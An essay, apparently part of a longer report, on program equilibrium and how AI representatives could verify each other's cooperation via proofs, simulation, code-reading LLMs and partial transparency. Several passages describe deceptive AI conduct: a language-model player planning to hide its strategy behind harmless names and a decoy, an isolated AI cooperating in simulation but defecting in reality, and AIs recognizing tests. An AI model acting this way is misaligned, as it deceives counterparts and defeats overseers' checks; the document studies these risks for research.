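Grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grounded FairBot does the same in a game played only once, by simulating the earlier rounds. Oesterheld showed how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, as long as they respond only to the opponent's last move.

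### Choosing the probability of unconditional cooperation

In the border game, a rival that always defects against grounded FairBot gets 3 with probability *e* and 0 otherwise, or 3*e* on average. A rival that always cooperates gets 2. Always defecting therefore does no better than always cooperating as long as *e* is at most 2/3.

Defecting some of the time doesn't help either. A rival that cooperates with probability *p* gets 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*p*, which increases with *p* whenever *e* is below 2/3. In the earlier condition, *a* is 1 and *b* is *e*, so *a* − *b* is greater than 1/3 for the same values of *e*.

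Unlike FairBot, grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. A smaller *e* makes this rarer but lengthens the simulations.

| *e* | Average runs when two grounded FairBots meet | Constant defector's payoff | Grounded FairBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

The upper limit on *e* depends on the payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI-run charitable funds that must each allocate $10,000. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each gets 40,000 units if both pay for climate work and 30,000 if both clean streets. A fund that cleans streets while the other pays for climate work gets 50,000. Against grounded FairBot, a fund that always cleans streets gets 30,000 + 20,000*e*, so cooperation is stable only if *e* is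 at most 1/2. The two AIs would probably contain different code because they have different causes, so copy-matching would fail, but grounded FairBot would still work.

A simulation shows only one sample of what the opponent might do. If a rival defects at random 10 percent of the time, FairBot finds no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot always defects. Grounded FairBot with *e* at 0.05 cooperates 90.5 percent of the time, which gives the rival an average payoff of 1.815, less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. This mild response suits a rival that makes occasional mistakes. But the rival's real move is independent of the simulated one, so about 9 percent of the time it raids the representative's territory while the representative respects the border. If a single raid could be fatal, the rival's lower average payoff would do little to make up for that risk.

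### More than two players

If a program with two opponents simulates both, the simulations multiply. When *e* is 0.05, each program starts 1.9 new simulations on average, those start 3.6 more, and so on. The process has about a 5 percent chance of ever finishing.

In some games, players can sustain cooperation by each simulating one other player chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which this works if *e* is at most 1/3. It works because defecting punishes everyone at once, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

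Other games require a player to punish the right opponent. In another of their examples, player 1 can take 3 units from player 2 or player 3 and give them to the other. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Suppose the representative is player 1, simulates player 2, and sees it defect. Player 2 may have betrayed the agreement, or it may be punishing player 3 for a betrayal in a simulation further down, so the representative can't know from one simulation which of them to punish.

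Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs use. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the first number below *e* tells it when to stop simulating. Suppose *e* is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. The program then works as follows:

1. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the list without its first two numbers. This list begins with 0.02, so each program makes an opening move.
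2. It runs them all again on the list without its first number. This list begins 0.31, 0.02, so each program responds to the opening moves.
3. It chooses its real action in light of both earlier rounds.

All the simulations stop at the same point because they use the same list, so they no longer multiply without end. A simulated program can't determine whether its move is the real one, because its list looks like any other. Each program also receives a full history of simulated rounds, so it can identify which program defected first and use strategies that depend on more than the last move.

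The program has to store its simulation results to keep the running time manageable. If it repeats every simulation each time it needs the result, the expected running time is infinite for small *e*, even though the program finishes with probability 1. But most of these simulations are duplicates. Three players need only three distinct simulations for each earlier round. When *e* is 0.05, there are 19 earlier rounds on average, so the program needs an average of 57 simulations.

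### What shared random numbers add

If all the players' programs receive the same list, simulation can sustain nearly everything that copy-matching can. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. Unlike in Tennenholtz's theorem, each player must get strictly more than its minimum, and the players can coordinate their random choices. For example, two players who want the same indivisible resource can use a shared coin toss to decide who takes it, so that each gets it half the time and they never fight over it. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, the treaties can be very unfair.

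The strategies in the proof punish any program that uses private random numbers, because the other programs can't check what it does with them. But private randomness can have legitimate uses, such as choosing a password. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld agreed that the rule could be relaxed in games where private randomness does no harm. He also said that the theorem relies on everyone using the same *e* and the same source of random numbers. If one player uses a slightly different *e*, the programs still finish, but the theorem no longer determines the outcome.

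The two sides can create a shared list without trusting each other. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each designer put a random string of bits in its program. The programs combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, and generate the list from the result. If one designer chooses its string at random, the other can't bias the result, as long as it must choose its own string before seeing the other's. A finite string can produce only a limited number of lists, so there is a longest possible simulation. A program that recognized it was in the last possible round would know that its move was real and could safely defect. Longer strings reduce what it could gain by defecting.

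### What simulation can't do without them

Without a shared list, each program uses its own random numbers, so two players may see different simulated histories. These differences don't matter in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games too, although the players can no longer coordinate their random choices. The border game and the game in which player 1 moves units between the others are both of this kind. In the second game, a player gains 5 by defecting but loses 3 to each of two punishments, so cooperation is stable if *e* is below 1/6.

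Punishments that several players must carry out together are harder to arrange. Suppose three pirates are dividing 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. If the pirates' simulations use shared random numbers, the two honest pirates see the same simulated defection and both hire lawyers, which makes defection unprofitable.

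Without shared random numbers, the first pirate can defect with probability 3/4. Each of the others then sees a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average, compared with 10 from cooperating. If the others punished by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate would still get about 10.66.

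Running more than one simulation can help in some games. In one trust game, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who then receives 6 and can return 4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns 4. Player 2 then does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time, which earns it 2.25 dollars on average instead of the 2 it would get by always returning 4. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 returns 4 in both, any chance of keeping everything lowers player 2's average payoff. A representative that must hand over resources first could use the same method, provided that the rival's program doesn't simulate the representative in turn.

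Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that learn about their opponents only by running them cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Such a program can respond only to behavior in simulations shorter than its own. A pirate can therefore choose to defect only in the longest simulations, where the others are least likely to notice. For two players, the impossibility result does not cover a large class of efficient outcomes, and nobody has yet shown whether simulation can sustain all of them.

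### When the two sides choose different designs

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that grounded FairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, even though grounded FairBot runs its opponent and FairBot searches for a proof. Let *A* be "FairBot cooperates with grounded FairBot", and let *B* be "grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. □*B* → *A*. (FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*.)
2. *A* → *B*. (Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, which cooperates.)
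3. □*B* → *B*. (This combines lines 1 and 2.)
4. *B*. (This is Löb's theorem, applied to line 3.)

FairBot and grounded FairBot both find the proof of *B* and cooperate. CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Line 2 already provides such a proof, so the argument for CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability *e*. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least *θ*. The two programs then cooperate if *θ* is at most 1 − *e*, or 0.95 when *e* is 0.05. If the rival's PrudentBot sets *θ* at 0.99, it defects, and grounded FairBot gets −0.05 on average. A smaller *e* therefore also lets the representative cooperate with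 rivals that set *θ* higher.

With *e* at most 2/3 and *θ* at most 1 − *e*, any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium. The copy-matching program defects against all four. Oesterheld assumes unlimited proof searches, but real searches have limits. Line 3 has the form that Critch's bounded theorem requires, so FairBot and grounded FairBot should still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Cooperation with PrudentBot is less certain, because bounded versions of PrudentBot already have trouble proving that other programs' searches fail.

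### Choosing between proof and simulation

Checking a proof supplied by the rival takes little compute, but simulation may require many complete runs of both sides' decision procedures. If each run takes an hour, two grounded FairBots with *e* set to 0.05 need about 20 hours on average. A rival with a strict time limit, like BudgetBot, might give up and defect.

Filan called these repeated runs wasteful, and Oesterheld suggested letting a compiler recognize the pattern and skip them. Since every run except the last copies "cooperate", the compiler can work out the result without running the chain. This shortcut is a simple kind of proof, so it works only when the relevant part of the code is readable.

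Simulation has the advantage when the rival's code is unreadable, but it requires a copy that the representative can run. Running a hostile superintelligence is dangerous, so the representative would have to isolate the copy. The copy might infer from its isolation that its move isn't real. In a program game, the programs receive only each other's code and random numbers, so they have no such clues. A real AI that acts on information from the outside world might notice that some of that information is missing, cooperate in the simulation, and defect in reality.

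Like FairBot, grounded FairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot. The designers could add a test like PrudentBot's, running the opponent against DefectBot to see whether it cooperates anyway. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* explains that such tests are weak because an opponent can recognize a simple program like DefectBot and behave differently than it would in the real match. Grounded FairBot's own simulation gives the opponent no substitute to recognize, because it runs the opponent against grounded FairBot itself.

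A rival's program that always cooperates may also be part of a trap. In the interview, Oesterheld describes a designer who picks at random from a series of programs. The first, CooperateBot, always cooperates. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later program tests behavior toward the one before it. An agent that meets CooperateBot might therefore be in a simulation run by one of the other programs, which would defect if the agent tried to exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld thinks exploiting unconditional cooperators makes sense when most of them are careless mistakes, as in online programming tournaments, but not when a knowledgeable opponent wrote the program. A representative would expect its rivals to choose their programs carefully, so it would have less to gain from testing whether they can be exploited.

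## What language models do when they read each other's programs

A programmer usually finds out what a short program does by reading it, without proving a theorem or running every case. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can do the same. A representative with this ability could read a rival's program and judge whether it will cooperate, without needing a proof or getting caught in the loop of two programs running each other. But unlike a FairBot with a sound proof system, such a representative can mistake a defector for a cooperator and get −1.

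### Tournaments before language models

People tried to automate this kind of reading before language models could do it. In 2013, LessWrong hosted a contest in which each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperates exactly when its opponent would cooperate with one particular program that always cooperates. An opponent could exploit this entry by recognizing that program and cooperating only with it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyze opposing programs went so badly that the top three finishers were programs that ignored the source code and played randomly.

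Other entrants wrote programs that looked for keywords. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled a tournament around 2014 in which programs checked whether their opponents contained a particular word. As he remembered it, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway. Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site, which limited the length and running time of programs. Many entries cooperated if they found a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Such a string doesn't change what a program does, so a defector can include it too. Filan still thought these checks were better than nothing for programs that could do so little computation.

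### Predicting what a program will do

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner measured how well twelve language models predict a program's behavior. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 programs, averaging 76 lines, that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads the code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the right answer.

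They also removed clues that could reveal a strategy. In one version, they deleted the comments and renamed the classes, the labeled blocks of code that contain each strategy. In another, they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for five of the models.

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | Scrambled names |
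|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before answering by default, and the other four models had instructions to reason step by step. Without those instructions, Mistral Small got only 40.2 percent right on the original code, which is worse than tossing a coin. Scrambling the names lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, so it must have been following the program's logic most of the time. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

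In the border game, cooperation is the better choice when *a* − *b* is above 1/3. A reader that is equally accurate on cooperators and defectors must therefore be right more than two-thirds of the time. With scrambled names, o4-mini's *a* − *b* is about 0.68, well above 1/3, while the small Qwen model's is 0.31, just below it.

But people wrote the SPARC programs to play the game, not to fool a language model. A rival with access to the representative's reader could test many defecting programs on it and submit one that it misjudges. Against that program, *b* would be close to 1, however accurate the reader was on average. The SPARC task is also easier than the representative's, because a program that always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator might still defect against the representative.

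### Writing and revising programs

In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both sides of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers ran ten series of ten matches, with ten rounds per match. Within each series, the model rewrote both programs between matches.

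For each match, the model described a strategy in prose and then turned it into a Python function. The model could study earlier results and the program its opponent had used in the previous match, but not the opponent's current program. The function did receive that code, but could analyze it only with ordinary programming tools.

The researchers gave the players three different goals. Some were told only to maximize their score. Others had to maximize it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, while defending themselves if necessary. The third group could mislead the opponent wherever that helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each program by how it responded to the opponent's previous program.

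All three types of player generally scored best against cooperative players. The other two types exploited cooperative players somewhat, but the losses were moderate, and deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents. Deceptive players tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Cooperative players mostly wrote defenses against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it.

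The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. The model still read the code between matches, and only 9.9 percent of the programs in later matches showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The programs themselves relied increasingly on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation without reading any code, so these results provide little evidence about whether reading code would produce cooperation in a game played only once.

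The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of player became more common over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mix. They also tested the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's color. In this game, the players that simply maximized their scores always took over.

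### A program with a hidden purpose

In its written plan, one deceptive player in the Coin Game noted that its opponent's program was completely predictable. Its own new program would simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the move with the best result. To hide this from a reader, the player planned to reuse the opponent's own functions so that the program looked familiar, give the simulation harmless names, and include a decoy function that appeared to follow a simple rule.

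The finished program had the harmless names but not the decoy. The loop that tries each move and predicts the reply is not hidden, so a reader who follows the logic can find it. SPARC suggests that language models can often follow a program's logic when names are meaningless, but it did not test names chosen to mislead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked whether models could replace exact copy-matching with a looser test of similarity. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3, working separately, each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5 percent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

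These programs could analyze code only with simple text tools, and the instructions suggested counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appeared in the code. Entrants in the human tournaments used the same kind of keyword check, and a defector could pass this one just as easily. The instructions also recommended tit for tat as a fallback, which could account for much of the cooperation.

### Computing a best response to known code

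In reinforcement learning, AI agents learn by trial and error. When several learn together, each has to adapt to others that are also changing, and it usually has to guess their policies from their past behavior. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead wrote the policies as code and gave each agent's code to a language model, which they call an approximate interpreter. The model infers what the code will do and writes a program that responds to it as well as possible.

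Their method improves the two players' programs in turn:

1. Keep one player's program fixed and show its code to the language model.
2. Have the model write a program for the other player.
3. Run the new program, and give the model any error messages along with a full record of the moves and rewards.
4. Use this feedback to revise the instructions to the model, and repeat until the allotted number of attempts runs out.
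5. Switch players and start again. At the end, keep the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

The researchers tested o4-mini in three games in which each player picks one of three actions and both receive the same payoff. In one, both get 11 if both choose the first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. This makes the best outcome risky for a player who has to guess what the other will do. When each player's code was available to the other, the programs reached the best outcome almost immediately in all three games.

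They did worse on a task where two agents move around a grid and must pick up each piece of food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average score was unstable and fell in later rounds of revision.

None of these tasks rewards betrayal, since the players share a goal. Lin and colleagues justify full disclosure by pointing to settings where agents have no reason to deceive each other. The language model reads the opponents' code while writing its programs, but the finished programs don't read it. If a rival changed its program afterwards, the representative's program would still respond to the old one.

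### Judging strategies written in prose

Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English and had language models judge them. In each encounter, one player can split a fixed sum equally or take all of it, and each strategy can make this choice depend on the text of the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided which choice the choosing player's strategy implied. Nine strategies played both roles against each other and themselves, which made 81 decisions.

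A strategy called Mirror, which shares exactly when the other player would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same encounters and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively.

Mirror is close to a prose version of FairBot, and it raises the same puzzle when it meets itself, because it is consistent for both copies to share or for both to take. Löb's theorem settles which outcome occurs for FairBot, but no such argument is available for Mirror. In one of its decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 compared Mirror to tit for tat, described it as cooperative in nature, and concluded that two copies would share. Glass defends this conclusion as the likely intention of whoever writes such a strategy, but it depends on the disposition of the model judging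 the strategy rather than on the strategy's text. In the tournament, one model judged both sides. A representative and a rival would each use their own model, and if the two models settled the puzzle differently, one side would cooperate while the other defected.

Misreadings also hurt the strategy that gets misread. In this game, a player gains 0.68 by taking instead of sharing, while the other player loses 3.43. A player therefore loses about five times as much when it is mistaken for an exploiter as when it shares with someone who didn't deserve it. A representative would have a strong reason to write its policy so that very different readers all understand it the same way.

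Two strategies can read each other accurately and still fail to cooperate, even if both reward cooperators and punish defectors. One of the nine strategies, Cooperation coalition, takes from players that share unconditionally, because their sharing helps defectors. Another, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. When the two meet, each takes from the other. PrudentBot also exploits unconditional cooperators, so a representative that used it could lose the cooperation of a rival that protects them.

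The tournament rules banned secret handshakes. The judge carried out each strategy exactly as it understood the text, so no player could write one strategy and follow another. Glass notes that misrepresented strategies would change the results and that, outside the game, people would have to investigate a system that might be trying to look good on their tests.

### Reading to exploit

A reader can use the same ability to exploit a program's weaknesses. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), language models played newly generated card games against fixed programs written by other models. The players received a step-by-step description of the opposing program's strategy in some matches but not in others.

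Players won an average of 0.72 more chips per game on the same deals when they knew the strategy. For five of the games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program, and they scored play from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

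Scores slightly above 1 are within sampling error. The two stronger models exploited the disclosed strategies almost perfectly, while the older Llama model gained nothing in these games from knowing them. One player's gain in these games is always the other's loss, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would help the players cooperate. It does show that a representative that discloses its policy needs one, such as FairBot, that remains safe when its opponent understands it completely.

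### From readable programs to weights

The SPARC programs have at most 278 lines, and Glass's nine strategies total about 500 words. People or language models wrote them in languages meant for reading. A neural network's policy is in its weights, which none of these experiments asked a model to read.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why one network can't simply take another's weights as input. First, a network may have billions of weights, and a network large enough to take them all in would be even harder for its opponent to read. Second, many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Training again from a different random start can also produce similar behavior from very different weights. A network reading the weights would have to recognize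 that such lists describe the same policy, and Lin and colleagues know of no workable way to do this.

When a language model carries out a prompt, what it does depends on how it interprets the prompt as well as on the wording. Disclosing a prompt such as "cooperate if the other side will" is therefore not enough to make a player's policy verifiable. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld described a player whose program consists of prompting a particular language model. Its opponent may know the prompt but not the weights, or may have the weights but be unable to do much with them. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders can often send questions to a deployed model without access to its weights.

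Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this difficulty by letting the submitted Python function make every move. Kimi K2 could not intervene once a match began, so an opponent didn't need to understand the model itself. But Kimi K2 could write a different program for the next match, so reading the current one gave the opponent no assurance beyond that match.

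## How much of a program a rival must see

A rival that can't read the representative's weights may still learn something about it by sending it questions, or by finding out which company built it and which model family it belongs to. FairBot and grounded FairBot can't use such partial information, because FairBot searches for proofs about the opponent's exact program and grounded FairBot runs that program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore extended their theory to partial transparency, in which each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code.

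### Acting on a belief

A belief is a list of candidate programs with a probability for each. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines what belief the opponent forms about each submitted program. Under full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the actual program. With no transparency, every program produces the same belief, so the players are playing the plain game.

Each program also has a caution parameter between 0 and 1. The program works out what it would do against each candidate, adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution parameter. Suppose the representative uses bounded FairBot and assigns probability 0.85 to facing another bounded FairBot and 0.15 to facing DefectBot. It would cooperate only with the other FairBot, so the total is 0.85. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and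 defects if its caution is 0.9.

This change removes FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. If the rival in this example is in fact DefectBot, the representative cooperates anyway and gets −1.

### Deviations that the other side can't see

Duclaux and colleagues identify a condition under which partial transparency achieves nothing. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what its opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there must be a substitute program that

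1. produces the same belief in the opponent as the original program, and
2. plays the chosen action when it receives that belief.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the plain game. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.) In the border game, only mutual defection remains. The proof is short:

1. Take any pure program equilibrium, and call the two players' actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. Let *x* be the action that pays player 1 the most against *a*₂.
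2. Player 1 has a substitute program that looks the same to player 2 and plays *x*.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *a*₂.
4. With the substitute, player 1 would get the most that anyone can get against *a*₂. But no switch is profitable in an equilibrium, so *a*₁ must already pay as much as *x*.
5. The same argument applies to player 2. Neither player can gain by changing only its own action, so *a*₁ and *a*₂ form a Nash equilibrium of the plain game.

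Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the plain game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because the programs can ignore their beliefs and always play the equilibrium actions.

The first four steps use only player 1's undetectable deviations, so one opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation in the border game. If the representative can change its action unseen, it defects in every pure equilibrium. The rival then gets −1 if it cooperates and at least 0 if it submits DefectBot, so it defects too. The representative therefore gains nothing from reading its rivals perfectly if they can't read it.

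Disclosure therefore helps only where it reveals behavior. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal can improve an employment contract only if it carries new information about what the worker did. A representative could publish 99 percent of its code and still deviate without detection if the hidden 1 percent can reverse its decision.

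Testing from the outside has the same weakness. If a rival sees only how the representative answers test questions, the representative could still do anything in other situations. Such tests deter betrayal only if the representative can't tell them from the real negotiation, and some AIs recognize tests.

The theorem covers the case where every deviation is invisible. Most real disclosures would expose some deviations and hide others, and Duclaux and colleagues studied these partial cases computationally.

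### Eight programs with full transparency

They started with full transparency and the payoffs of the border game. Their library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot, CupodBot, and four programs that run the opponent against simple test programs:

- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
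- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

The researchers then computed every equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and each gets 2. In the second, both always defect and each gets 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. On average, both players then cooperate in 11 of 18 matches and each gets 1.5.

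Bounded FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player picks it with probability at least 1/9. Such an equilibrium can also include less discriminating programs, such as CooperateBot. If your opponent picks CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and bounded FairBot one-third of the time, DefectBot earns you 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against bounded FairBot. That averages 2, which is no more than you would get by cooperating.

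To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixes of programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, and bounded FairBot was present in every one. When the researchers added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against bounded FairBot, the share that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 percent.

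The outcomes of two matches in this library depend on the open question of how long a proof of a failed search must be. The main results assume that bounded FairBot can't find the proofs it needs in those matches. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 percent of the populations reached full cooperation.

### Transparency thresholds

For partial transparency, the researchers blurred the signal so that each program produces a belief centered on itself and similar programs. A candidate program's probability is proportional to e^(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is its distance from the actual program and a larger *T* means more blur. They measured distance in two ways. Behavioral distance is the number of opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. Syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger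 program. For instance, OBot and DefectBot act differently only against CooperateBot, so they are hard to tell apart from a behavioral signal.

The transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits. The table shows the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

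| Caution | Behavioral signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioral signals and caution 0.8, every equilibrium at level 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioral transparency where they cycle without settling. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, as it does under full transparency.

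Full caution requires full transparency because, under partial transparency, a belief always leaves some probability on every candidate program. One candidate is DefectBot, and Bounded FairBot would defect against it, so the total probability of cooperation stays below 1.

The amount of information a signal carries is also a poor guide to its usefulness. At caution 0.5, cooperation needs half as much transparency with syntactic signals as with behavioral ones, but at 0.8 and 0.9 it needs more with syntactic signals. Two signals can remove the same amount of uncertainty but separate different pairs of programs, and a signal's usefulness depends on whether it separates cooperators from defectors.

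All these figures depend on the chosen library. Both players know that the opponent is one of eight short programs, and the transparency level measures how close a player is to identifying which one. A rival facing a superintelligence has no such list, so it can't conclude that seeing 48 percent of the representative would be enough. The thresholds also depend on the open matches. If bounded FairBot finds the missing proofs, cooperative equilibria at high caution also appear in isolated ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

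An older model of imitation supports the broad pattern. In *The evolution of cooperation through imitation*, players can recognize an opponent's behavior before they interact. Long-run outcomes are fully efficient if recognition is perfect, and otherwise improve as recognition becomes more accurate. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always sustains at least as much cooperation.

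### One number instead of the code

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program learns only a single number, which may be noisy, measuring how differently the two programs make the present decision.

In the paper's simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the reported difference is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, the reported difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

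Suppose you lower your threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often. The thresholds are now 0.1 apart, so you cooperate only if your random number is at most 0.8, or 80 percent of the time. Your opponent cooperates if its number is at most 0.9, or 90 percent of the time. In the border game, your cooperation lowers your payoff by 1 and your opponent's raises it by 3, so you get 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 instead of 2. Other changes to your threshold also lower your payoff, so this pair of programs is an equilibrium.

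A single number measuring the difference between two programs can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least its security value, if the measure is suitably chosen. The number can even be limited to 0 or 1. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, these outcomes include very unfair ones, but those require a peculiar measure. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats the players symmetrically, rates no program as closer to a given program than its own copy, and reveals little when the difference is large. This result covers symmetric games in which each action contributes separately to the payoffs, including the border game. For a representative, a fair measure of similarity could therefore rule out some of the lopsided treaties that full disclosure allows.

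A single number is also easier for a neural network to use than another network's weights. The researchers trained pairs of small networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, with each network in turn learning its best response to the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random networks, and 26 of these 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The networks unlearned some of their cooperation when they trained against each other, so the average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection.

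This approach needs a trustworthy source for the similarity score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator, or visible evidence that the same code base produced both programs. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when someone simply tells them a score. Six of nine models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all at 100 percent.

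The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the source was random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized these scores as noise, but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Models that rated how similar they were to others also tended to give high ratings, even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. An adversary could exploit a model that trusts such scores by giving it a meaningless number. Deviations can go undetected even with an honest score from test questions, because two programs can agree on every question and still act differently at the border.

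### How reliable detection must be

The border game illustrates how much detection is enough. Suppose the representative has submitted a program that cooperates, and considers secretly switching to one that defects. The rival inspects the program and cooperates unless the inspection raises an alarm. The inspection catches a switch with probability *q* and raises a false alarm about an honest program with probability *f*.

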